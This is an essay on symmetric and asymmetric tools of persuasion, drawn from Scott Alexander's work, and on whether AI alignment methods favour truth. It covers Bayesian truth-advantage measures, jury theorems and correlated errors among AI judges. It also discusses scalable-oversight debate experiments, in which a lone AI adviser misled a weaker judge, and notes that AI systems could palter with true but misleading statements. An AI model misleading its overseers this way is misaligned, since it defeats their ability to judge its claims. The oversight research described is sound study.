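# Symmetric and Asymmetric Tools of Persuasion, and Whether AI Alignment Methods Can Favour the Truth

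## Where the distinction comes from

A symmetric tool of persuasion works equally well whether or not its user is right. A film with a stirring soundtrack can win viewers over to a good policy or a bad one, and a threat frightens people whatever cause it serves. An asymmetric tool works better for one kind of claim or user than for another. Most people use the term for tools that work better for true claims, as mathematical proof does. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now argue with people, and because the methods developers use to shape those systems may favour true claims, false claims or neither.

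The terms come from Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, who wrote of symmetric and asymmetric "weapons" in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a March 2017 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, credits him with the coinage. Soon afterwards, Dan from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, called "asymmetric vs. symmetric tools" one of the main frameworks he used, though he wished for better terminology. He also applied the idea beyond argument. A productivity trick helps a person get more done on any project, good or bad, whereas a rationality technique helps mainly when the project is worth doing.

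### Two articles on the weakness of facts

Alexander was answering two articles from the same month. In *The Problem With Facts*, Tim Harford (2017) described how American tobacco companies survived the discovery that smoking causes cancer. The companies promised their own research, pointed to other possible causes of lung cancer, and belittled the studies that went against them. Later they told journalists the story was old news. These tactics held off regulation for decades, although the scientists had the facts on their side.

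Harford, a British economics journalist, gave three reasons why facts fail to persuade people. People remember a simple falsehood more easily than a complicated correction. Facts are often dull. And a fact that threatens someone's identity can strengthen their opposing belief, which political scientists call the backfire effect. He proposed making people curious about science by telling human stories about it. He drew on a study by the law and psychology professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that scientifically knowledgeable people were more divided along party lines on charged questions, while scientifically curious people were not.

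The second article addressed American leftists who had given up on debating the far right, including some who favoured force. In *“Debate” Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017), Nathan Robinson agreed that "Purely Logical Debate" does not work on such opponents, but recommended rhetoric in its place. He still wanted people to reason, but he borrowed Aristotle's division of persuasion into logic, the speaker's character and the listeners' emotions, and complained that his own side relied too heavily on logic.

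### Winning by coincidence

Alexander objected to both remedies because the other side can use them too. If a public health institute films a smoker dying of lung cancer, a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. Alexander expected the two films to be equally convincing if both sides hired good film-makers, whatever the facts about smoking. He thought the same of emotional speeches, which worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler, and of violence, which is no more effective when used by the side that is right.

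Logical argument is different, Alexander wrote: "when done right, it can only prove things that are true." Valid reasoning from false premises can reach a false conclusion, so this holds only when the premises are true and the steps are valid. His claim was about ideal conditions, in which everyone is intelligent, wise and charitable, and he allowed that such conditions may never occur. Under them, the side that is right will have stronger evidence, more experts to cite and more compelling moral principles.

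Alexander defined an asymmetric weapon as one that is stronger in the hands of "the good guys". That definition is about people, while his point about logic is about statements, so the two match only when the good side also has the true beliefs. He made this assumption explicit two years later in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, where he also worried that reasoned debate can sometimes favour the wrong answer.

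Alexander argued that violence does not itself favour good causes, even if they attract more people and so raise bigger armies, because the extra soldiers were won by earlier persuasion. Opponents of fascism outnumber fascists because most people considered fascism and rejected it, not because of any fighting. Fighting probably reduces the advantage that a good cause gains from persuasion, since it rewards whoever is more ruthless.

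His main conclusion from this was that without asymmetric weapons, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence." In some years the left has the better orator and in others the right does, so over time each should win about half of its contests. This even split is the weakest part of the argument, because it requires both sides to have equal talent and money in the long run. A side with a lasting advantage in either could keep winning with purely symmetric tools. But the conclusion does not depend on an even split, since a side that wins every contest because it is richer would have won even if it had been wrong.

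Whether rhetoric is neutral has been disputed since antiquity. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he could beat a doctor in a contest for the post of physician if a crowd were choosing, and he compares his art to boxing, which a man can use against friends as well as enemies. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* agrees that speakers can misuse the art, but holds that true and just things naturally tend to prevail and are "practically always easier to prove", so speakers are to blame when they lose. On Aristotle's view, rhetoric somewhat favours the truth, and Alexander's division of tools into symmetric and asymmetric would be too simple.

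### The conditions for a productive debate

Robinson had written as though the left had tried logical debate and watched it fail. Alexander replied that hardly anyone had tried it. He set out five minimum conditions for a debate that could do any good:

1. Two people with opposing views talk or write to each other, and each listens. A newspaper column does not count, and neither does a reader's comment that the columnist will never see.
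2. Both have chosen to take part, in the hope of getting something useful out of it.
3. They treat each other with respect and look for the truth together. Each assumes that the other is about as intelligent, and accepts that either of them may turn out to be wrong.
4. No audience is cheering for quick and biting replies, and the two can stop to look up simple matters of fact.
5. They agree on what the question is and try to stick to it.

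Each condition removes a way of winning that has nothing to do with being right. A cheering audience rewards wit and speed, and a speaker who can change the subject never has to concede a point. The conditions define what "done right" means in practice, but they also narrow the claim considerably, because very little political argument meets them. When Alexander searched the internet for people debating supporters of Donald Trump, the first result was a video of people shouting over one another at what looked like a rally.

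His positive evidence that such debate works is weak. He compared it to cognitive psychotherapy, in which a patient who believes everyone hates her examines the evidence with a therapist over several months and may test the belief, for instance by predicting what her boyfriend will say when she asks him. He also quoted Trump supporters who had read his own essay against Trump. Several called it the best case they had seen and said it had shifted some of their views, though they would still not vote for Clinton. Those readers had chosen to read a long political essay on his blog, and they were reporting on themselves. Their comments show that some people in the other camp will listen to an argument, but they are weak evidence about voters at large.

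Alexander acknowledged that debate of this kind proceeds one person at a time and works only on people who are willing to talk in good faith and able to follow the issues. Even then, it is extremely slow and yields partial victories. He thought it worthwhile because small shifts can matter. He estimated that changing the minds of 2% of people would have reversed three of the previous four American presidential elections. He also hoped that the people most open to argument, such as scientists and writers, have influence beyond their numbers.

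For larger audiences, he suggested procedures with some of the same virtues. Two journalists who disagree about gun statistics could write an article together and include only what both approve. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration. He also mentioned bets and prediction markets, in which people stake money on what will happen.

Alexander still accepted the use of symmetric tools. He wrote that if he met Stalin and happened to have a gun, he would shoot, even though only luck had given the gun to him and not to Stalin. The other side will make films and speeches, so a side that makes none is at a disadvantage. But he warned against treating such tools as a long-term solution, because the next talented opponent can take back whatever ground they gain.

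Alexander used a parable to explain why an opponent who is wrong would agree to a fair test. A psychiatrist has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient, and who is powerful enough to have her committed. She proposes that they both take the medicine, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. Alexander added that in half of all such cases the psychiatrist is the one who recovers. Both accept the test because each expects it to prove them right, and they don't have to agree beforehand on which of them is deluded.

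### Whether facts work on people

All of this assumes that evidence can persuade people at all, which Harford had seemed to deny when he wrote that facts are "toothless". Alexander pointed out that Harford made his case with facts, citing a series of psychological studies and expecting readers to believe them. He made the same point about people who think facts fail on only half the population. He argued that they should worry that they belong to that half, and that they could rule this out only by using facts and logic.

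Alexander's criticism applies to the sweeping version of the claim but not to a more careful one. Harford had also written that facts help people who are seeking the truth, and that the trouble begins when people reason to defend a political identity. Someone who believes that can offer evidence to curious readers without contradicting themselves. Alexander admitted that his criticism was slightly unfair.

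The experimental record is a better guide, and it largely supports Alexander. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Brendan Nyhan (2021) reviewed the experiments that had made the backfire effect famous, which he and fellow political scientist Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006. Students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles also contained a correction. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. The other three showed no such effect.

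Other researchers ran many more experiments of this kind and found no backfire. The two teams then ran a study together, which Alexander held up as a model of how to disagree. In that study, correcting a statement by Trump about crime made the beliefs of both his supporters and his opponents more accurate. Nyhan concluded that backfire is extremely rare and that corrections usually help at least somewhat.

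His review gives less support to Alexander's hope that small gains will build up over the years. The effects of corrections often fade, and politicians keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. Around the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

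Correcting a belief may change little else, even when the correction lasts. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* describes experiments that tested fact-checks of pro-Kremlin claims, including some in Russia during the war. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but did not change their views of the war. Alexander could fairly answer that these studies do not test the kind of debate he had in mind, because a fact-check is a one-way message and so fails his first condition. They do show that accurate information has a modest and often short-lived effect on its own.

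### How developers shape a language model

Alexander was writing about people arguing with each other. When an AI system does the persuading, its developer has determined much of how it will argue before any conversation starts.

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. It contains a vast number of settings, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does better at its task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of development. During pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model, and it picks up patterns of language and a broad range of information. The resulting base model has been trained on both accurate and inaccurate writing, and can continue a conspiracy pamphlet as fluently as a medical textbook.

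Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards some and penalises others, so that the rewarded kind becomes more common. The rewards can be based on which answers people prefer or, for mathematics and programming, on automatic checks such as running code to see whether it works.

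A company that builds a product on a finished model can steer it further with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt does not change the model's weights. The company might use it to restrict the model to questions about train tickets, or to have it argue for a particular candidate.

Alignment is the work of making a model show the behaviour, belief or value that its developer has chosen as a target. Writers often reserve the word for good targets such as honesty, but the same techniques can install other targets, which is why *Position* (2026), a paper on censorship, describes alignment methods as dual-use technology. An automatic code check passes or fails depending on whether the code works, while a system prompt can carry one party's message as easily as its rival's. Which of the methods developers use resemble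 logic, and which resemble documentaries?

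## What makes a tool favour the truth, and how to measure it

Answering that question requires a more precise definition than Alexander gave. People who call a tool asymmetric may mean that it favours true claims, good aims, legitimate authority, or simply one side of a conflict. These advantages often occur together, but each can occur without the others, and a training method that secures one may not help secure the rest.

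### Four meanings of "asymmetric"

In the loosest sense, a tool is asymmetric if it favours one side. LessWrong defines the term this way, and its entry cites the writer Davis Kingsley's warning that the favoured side may be the bad one. Television advertising favours whoever has more money, and a decision process that takes up many evenings favours people with free time, regardless of who is right.

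The wiki entry *Asymmetric institution* has a more useful version, which describes institutions that give influence to people with a particular quality and also limit how those people can use it. Science gives status to researchers whose results other people can repeat, so it does not help most people's pet theories. GiveWell gains influence by evaluating charities against strict criteria, but it can recommend only the charities that meet them.

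The rationality technique that Dan described favours good aims, because it helps mainly when a project is worth doing. Logic favours true claims, but a true claim can serve a bad aim. Alexander mentions accurate research that tobacco companies funded to draw attention away from smoking. A perfect filter for false claims would have let all of it through. A false claim can also serve a good aim, as when a doctor exaggerates the risks of smoking and the patient quits.

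Legitimate authority concerns who has the right to decide, not who is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the view of the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some citizens judge political questions better than others but rejects rule by the most competent few, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and the people left out could rightly object. A panel of experts could therefore be more accurate than the electorate and still have no right to overrule it. An AI model that obeyed only instructions carrying its owner's password would favour authority without favouring truth, because it would repeat a falsehood at the owner's request and ignore a stranger's correction.

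Values raise a further difficulty, because there may be no facts to check them against. A developer can check whether a model's statements about vaccines are accurate, but no experiment will settle whether the model ought to be blunt or gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that judgments of taste may only express desires, and reports that philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. It also points out that if a society has already settled on a moral standard, that agreement is itself a fact, and people can ask whether a later decision fits it. This test cannot show that the standard is a good one.

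Many practical decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of value. When a parliament votes on health spending, it has to estimate how many lives the money would save, which is a question of fact, and decide how much weight those lives should have against other uses of the money, which is a question of value. A tool that favours the truth can help with the estimate without changing the weight the parliament gives those lives.

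### Putting a number on the truth advantage

Suppose a persuader sometimes argues for true claims and sometimes for false ones, with the same skill and effort and before the same kind of judge. A tool's truth advantage is how much more often the judge accepts the true claims. If the judge reports a degree of belief instead of a yes or no, it is how much further the persuader moves that belief when the claim is true. A symmetric tool has a truth advantage of zero, and a tool that works better for false claims has a negative one.

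A judge can use the same figures to work out how much to learn from the outcome. Suppose a claim survives a test, such as an hour of cross-examination, with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 80 true claims and 60 false ones would survive. A claim picked at random therefore has a 50% chance of being true before the test, and an 80/140, or 57%, chance if it survives. If 60 of each had survived, the chance would have stayed at 50%, even if the cross-examination had looked impressive.

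Statisticians call 0.8 divided by 0.6 the likelihood ratio, here about 1.33. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, uses it as a multiplier:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of surviving if true ÷ chance of surviving if false)

Passing the test changes even odds to 4 to 3, which is the same 57%. A claim with a 10% chance of being true rises only to about 13%. Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it, because 20 true claims and 40 false ones fail, which lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 33%.

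A single test of this quality is weak evidence, but the multipliers from several tests compound. If a claim survives ten such independent tests, confidence in it rises from 50% to about 95%. This is the arithmetic behind Alexander's hope that a weak signal can win in the end. The calculation doesn't hold if the tests overlap, since a second cross-examiner who asks the same questions adds nothing.

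The difference between the two probabilities measures how much a persuader gains from having a true claim, while their ratio measures how much credibility a claim gains by passing the test. Suppose a test that passes 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones is replaced by a stricter test that passes 20% and 15%. The ratio is still 4 to 3, so a claim that passes gains as much credibility as before. But the difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5, so a persuader gains less from having a true claim.

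Both figures also depend on which false claims are tested. If persuaders can pick the lies most likely to succeed, the 0.6 will rise and the advantage will shrink. A researcher who draws false claims at random may therefore overstate the truth advantage the tool would have against people who choose their lies carefully.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed a measure of this kind for AI systems. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The measure, called the agent score difference, compares a judge's belief in the true answer after an AI system has argued for it with the judge's belief in the false answer after the system has argued for that. It is the logarithm of the first belief minus the logarithm of the second. If the beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, the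 difference is about 0.29.

That is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the cross-examination example, but the likelihood ratio is based on the share of claims that pass, and a judge can use it to decide how much to believe a claim that has passed. The agent score difference measures how much better a system does by arguing for the truth, based on the judge's stated degrees of belief. That advantage matters for training because a system rewarded for persuading the judge will learn to tell the truth only if doing so earns more reward.

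Earlier experiments had mostly measured how often the judge reached the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explained the flaw in this measure by imagining a judge who believes whatever the AI system chooses to say. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The credulous judge would therefore score above 90% without checking anything. The agent score difference would be zero, because this judge would believe a lie just as readily.

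A judge's prior knowledge makes a tool's effect harder to measure. Someone who already knows that Paris is in France will accept that claim more readily than its denial, whatever the persuader says. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers have to compare the truth advantage when the judge uses the tool with the truth advantage when the judge hears no argument. They also need questions whose answers they already know, which excludes the hard cases, where nobody knows the answer.

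### What happens when many judges vote

Asking more judges can strengthen a weak truth advantage. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785 with what is now called his jury theorem. He assumed that each judge has the same probability of being right, that it is above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of judges and approaches certainty.

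With 101 judges, the majority is correct when at least 51 vote correctly. If each judge is right with probability p, the chance of exactly k correct votes is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101, times p to the power k, times (1 − p) to the power 101 − k. Adding these chances for every k from 51 to 101 gives the last column of the table, and the same method gives the column for 11 judges.

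| Accuracy of each judge | Correct majority, 11 judges | Correct majority, 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 37% | 16% |

At an accuracy of 0.60, the 101 judges cast about 61 correct votes on average, and the count typically varies by about 5 either way. The majority is wrong only when the count falls more than 10 below the average, which seldom happens. If the judges are equally accurate whichever answer is right, one judge's vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5, while the majority verdict of all 101 multiplies them by more than 40.

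Voting amplifies whatever advantage or disadvantage individual judges have in finding the truth. If each judge is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is wrong in five cases out of six. If a persuasive falsehood pulls most people's accuracy slightly below 50%, adding more people makes the result worse.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters' errors are independent. Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but they don't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other things that push many votes the same way, such as shared evidence, a shared method, or a courtroom so hot that nobody can concentrate. If a witness lies convincingly, the whole jury is likely to go wrong.

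Suppose we change the example so that the evidence is sound in 75% of cases and misleading in the other 25%. Each judge is right with probability 0.70 when the evidence is sound and 0.30 when it is misleading, so each still has an overall accuracy of 0.60. But a majority of 101 judges is now almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Adding a thousand more judges would not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general result of this kind, in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible at any size.

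Developers now face the same problem with AI judges. They often use language models to decide which of two answers is better, and sometimes train other models on the verdicts. They may poll several models and take the majority view to guard against the quirks of any single one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. The task was to label whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.

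Kohli measured the average correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. For k judges with average correlation r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra models could have raised that figure above about 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human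 annotators as the correct answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be shared readings that differ from the human one.

Choosing better judges doesn't remove the correlation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies, each of which picked the better answer 91–93% of the time on a standard test. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, higher than among weaker models, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found that models from the same developer are especially alike, but Hossain and colleagues found that using different companies' models made little difference.

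Their results also show why independence shouldn't be pursued for its own sake. A vote from an independent but poor judge can be worth less than one from an accurate judge who repeats what others have said. Adding weaker models to a panel of three leading ones roughly doubled its effective number of judges, but lowered its majority-vote accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%.

A majority vote can reject a right answer that some of the voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an attractive mistake could win the vote, much as a good speech can win over a crowd.

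### Checks and penalties

If voting only amplifies an advantage, the advantage must come from another source, and the simplest is a check that true claims pass more often than false ones. A salesman who says that a vacuum cleaner will pick up sand can demonstrate it on the carpet, which will expose him if he is lying. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, verifying that two numbers multiply to give a third is much easier than finding the two numbers. Computer scientists have extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover.

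Penalties can make an occasional check more effective. Suppose a liar gains £100 if he isn't caught, and inspectors catch one lie in four. His expected gain before any fine is £75, so a fine of more than £300 makes lying unprofitable on average. The fine favours the truth only because inspectors catch liars more often than they accuse honest people. If they punished both equally often, the fine would discourage true claims as much as false ones, and raising it would make people say less without making them more honest.

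Bets and reputations work similarly, by penalising people for being wrong. *Asymmetric institution* notes, however, that someone can win bets for years, build a reputation for accuracy, and then say false things that people believe because of that record. Nothing exposes the change unless the person keeps betting.

### Reading silence as bad news

Checks and penalties deal with false statements, but a persuader can also mislead by leaving things out. The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) examines when this works, using the example of a salesman who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality and earns more commission the more he sells. The salesman can show or hide any piece of data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

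A salesman may reveal bad data as well as good, because the buyer draws conclusions from his silence. Suppose products come in ten equally common grades of quality, from 1 to 10, and every salesman stays silent. The buyer will assume an average grade of 5.5. Salesmen with a 6 or better then gain by revealing their grade, and once they do, silence means a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Now those with a 4 or a 5 gain by revealing theirs. The average for silence falls to 2, so those with a 3 reveal it, and then to 1.5, so those with a 2 do the same. Only salesmen with the worst product stay silent, so the buyer knows that silence means a grade of 1.

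Milgrom's more general proof doesn't need the grades. Whatever the salesman reports must earn him at least as much as showing everything, because he could have shown everything. So the buyer's estimate is never lower than full disclosure would have made it. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. They must therefore match full disclosure in every case, and the buyer learns the truth about the product without having to trust the salesman.

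This strong advantage for the truth comes from strong assumptions: the salesman cannot lie, showing data costs him nothing, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. If a real buyer doesn't know whether a damaging safety test exists, she can't infer anything from the salesman's silence about it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the available facts. The salesman then shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the weakest fact she has seen. Her suspicion protects her from being fooled on average, but she no longer learns everything relevant. A less suspicious buyer would fall for paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. An AI system with a vast store of facts could palter very well.

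Real people are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. A disclosure rule that favours the truth with an experienced judge can therefore favour concealment with a new one.

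### Choosing what to investigate

Even a perfectly rational judge who always hears the full results can end up serving the persuader's interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Both he and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The law requires the prosecutor to report his full results truthfully, but he decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call.

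If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

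Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. She cannot do better by ignoring an incriminating result, because it is evidence of guilt. Its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or about 2.3, which is exactly enough to raise a 30% belief in guilt to 50%. The prosecutor has set up the investigation to incriminate as many innocent people as possible without that belief falling below 50%.

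By the simplest measure this investigation favours the truth, because it leads the judge to convict every guilty defendant but only 43% of the innocent ones. Yet it does not make her more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence she is still right in 70, made up of the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. The evidence is informative, but all the benefit goes to the prosecutor. A positive truth advantage therefore does not show that a judge gains from listening.

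The damage depends on how much certainty the judge demands. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted for every 100 people tried, and the conviction rate would fall to about 33%. A higher standard forces him to run a more informative investigation.

The prosecutor succeeds where Milgrom's salesman fails because he chooses what to investigate before the evidence exists. The salesman already has the data, so the buyer can ask what he is hiding. The prosecutor hides nothing, so the judge has no omission to be suspicious of. The tobacco companies likewise gained influence by deciding which questions scientists would answer.

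### An opponent who replies

A defence lawyer could help the judge by ordering the tests that the prosecutor avoided. The main reason to expect argument between opponents to give truth an advantage is that an opponent has a motive to find the weakest point in a claim and show it to the judge, who may not know which question to ask. This advantage exists only if good replies are easier to find against false claims than against true ones. If an opponent can make a true claim look as bad as a false one, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

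Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on a small scale with AI systems, using 100 school mathematics problems. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, judged arguments from stronger ones. The truth advantage was largest in AI debate, where two systems defended opposite answers. A single argument from one side gave no larger an advantage than no argument at all. The judge did even worse when it could question a lone adviser, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead it. The questions were easy and the models date from 2024, so the result is only a first indication of what an opponent contributes.

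When several informed parties try to influence one listener, adding another can leave the listener worse informed if revealing evidence is costly, as when each side has to pay for its own laboratory report. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that each party then tends to reveal less when the others reveal more. If lying or concealing evidence carries a penalty instead, each party tends to reveal more when the others do, under certain conditions.

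## When open argument favours the wrong side

An exchange in which nobody lies or hides anything can still leave people further from the truth. Alexander's 2019 essay *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* explains how this could happen.

### How more study can make people more wrong

Alexander thought that studying a question could make people less accurate before it made them more accurate, even if unlimited intelligence, evidence and time might let them work everything out. He expected this to happen on some questions because some arguments are harder to understand than others. If the easy arguments mostly favour the wrong answer and the hard ones favour the right answer, an honest student who starts with the easy ones will be misled before reaching the truth. Alexander called such questions epistemic traps. Studying one makes people more wrong until they reach a turning point, which may take more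 study than anyone has yet done.

Suppose the right answer to a question is yes, and a student begins with 50% confidence in it. She can find three easy arguments for no and five hard ones for yes, and each argument doubles the odds of the answer it supports. After the three easy arguments, the odds on yes are 1 to 8, so her confidence in yes has dropped to 11%. She has to master three hard arguments to get back to 50%, and all five to reach 80%. If she stops after the easy ones, she would have been better off considering no arguments at all, and polling more students like her would make the majority more reliably wrong.

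But the student is wrong to treat the arguments she has heard as a fair sample of all the arguments. If she knew that easy arguments on such questions tend to mislead, she would discount them. A perfectly rational person gives each piece of evidence only the weight it deserves, so learning more does not make her less accurate on average across many questions. Alexander's argument therefore applies to particular questions where nobody can tell in advance that the easy arguments mislead, or to people who are less than perfectly rational.

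### Alexander's examples

Alexander's views on the minimum wage changed every five years. At 15 he favoured it because poor people need money. At 20 he opposed it because introductory economics had taught him that it destroys jobs. At 25 he had read studies suggesting that it might not, and favoured it again. By 30 he described himself as hopelessly confused. He knew of one review of 64 studies that found no harm and another of more than 100 that found serious harm, and of one survey in which almost 80% of economists approved of minimum wages and another in which 73% disapproved.

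This shows that a thoughtful person can change his mind repeatedly. Economists still dispute the right answer, so it doesn't show that he was moving away from the truth. Alexander acknowledged that the sequence partly reflects which arguments he happened to hear first.

Habits that people can't explain are a better example. Alexander hated making phone calls, and his parents, who preferred reasoning with him to giving orders, got him to admit that he had no good reason. He made the calls and was unhappier for it. One of his readers has since supplied a reason, which is that the caller has to respond at once without seeing the other person's face. Alexander tries not to argue his autistic patients out of their habits in the same way. Many of them make repetitive movements, such as flapping their hands, and a psychiatrist can easily get them to agree that the movements put other people off.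 Few patients can say what good the movements do, although there are neurological theories that would explain it.

This example depends less than the others on Alexander's opinions about public affairs, because people can tell whether giving up a habit has made them miserable. It is still anecdotal, and people sometimes benefit from being talked out of an aversion. Alexander had compared good debate to psychotherapy. The trouble in the phone-call case came from dismissing a reason because he couldn't put it into words. His parents could have given weight to his dislike and still reasoned with him.

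Alexander also thinks the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year. He estimated that this would cost $2 per person, and that even slightly better decisions would repay the cost hundreds of times over. But he expected to lose the argument on television or Twitter, where an opponent could just ask why he wants to give money to millionaires while single mothers starve. He cited polling in which only 9% of Americans wanted to raise congressional pay.

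He offered no evidence that higher pay would attract better politicians. He also wrote that the issue hardly ever comes up, so the polling cannot show that debate turned people against the idea. His point about format is stronger. A medium that allows ten seconds per speaker favours whoever has the shorter case, and the slogan would probably win whether or not he was right about pay.

Alexander's largest example is Britain around 1900, where he believed that people who knew more economics and social science were more likely to be socialists. Many poor and middle-class people resisted communism for reasons such as king, country and God. He wrote that the first good economic arguments against socialism, from Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, were still 25 years away, and that top economists agreed "almost unanimously" until the 1950s that socialism would help the economy. On his account,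 educated people had reasoned their way to the wrong conclusion, while people with poor arguments were right, perhaps by coincidence.

Other evidence contradicts parts of this history. Alfred Marshall, a leading British economist of the period, admired the socialists and wanted the state to do more, but quotations in Club Troppo's *Alfred Marshall* (2015) show he was also convinced that collectivist control would damage wealth and human character. Alexander's readers pointed out that Henry George, who influenced many British and American socialists, had doubted that central planning would work, and that the nineteenth-century German politician Eugen Richter had foreseen communism's failures. Mises and Hayek were arguing with socialist economists well before the 1950s, so the profession was not close to unanimous.

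The example also assumes that the socialists were wrong, and Alexander told any communist readers to think of another example. Readers who share his assumption can explain the history without supposing a trap. One suggested that something about intellectuals' social position biases them to the left, since many stayed on the left after the evidence against communism had become strong.

### Reason against tradition

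Alexander's worry grew out of his Slate Star Codex review of *The Secret Of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich credits human success to inherited culture more than to raw intelligence. One of his examples is manioc, or cassava, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the bitter varieties, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a sensible cook might skip the other steps as a waste of time, and her family would develop chronic poisoning years later. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the traditional processing methods, and some Africans who eat it as a staple still suffer from cyanide poisoning.

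Benquo (2019), in *Reason isn't magic*, objected that this comparison is unfair to reason because it sets perhaps a day's thought by people just trying to get by against centuries of trial and error. People who tell the story also chose it because the harm was unusually hard to notice, and they leave out the lives reasoning has saved. It is even uncertain whether people were worse off overall, because skipping the processing saved a great deal of labour and the crop may have prevented famines.

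These are good objections to a general preference for tradition, but they don't rule out traps. A poison that takes years to act will mislead anyone who judges a recipe by how people feel the next day. The manioc story itself is less certain. One of Benquo's readers suggested that Amazonian peoples may have evolved some resistance to cyanide. In *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution*, Alexander quoted a reader who said a colleague from central east Africa would probably dispute Henrich's account. People there know that manioc can make them sick, keep it away from children and goats, and eat it mainly when better crops fail.

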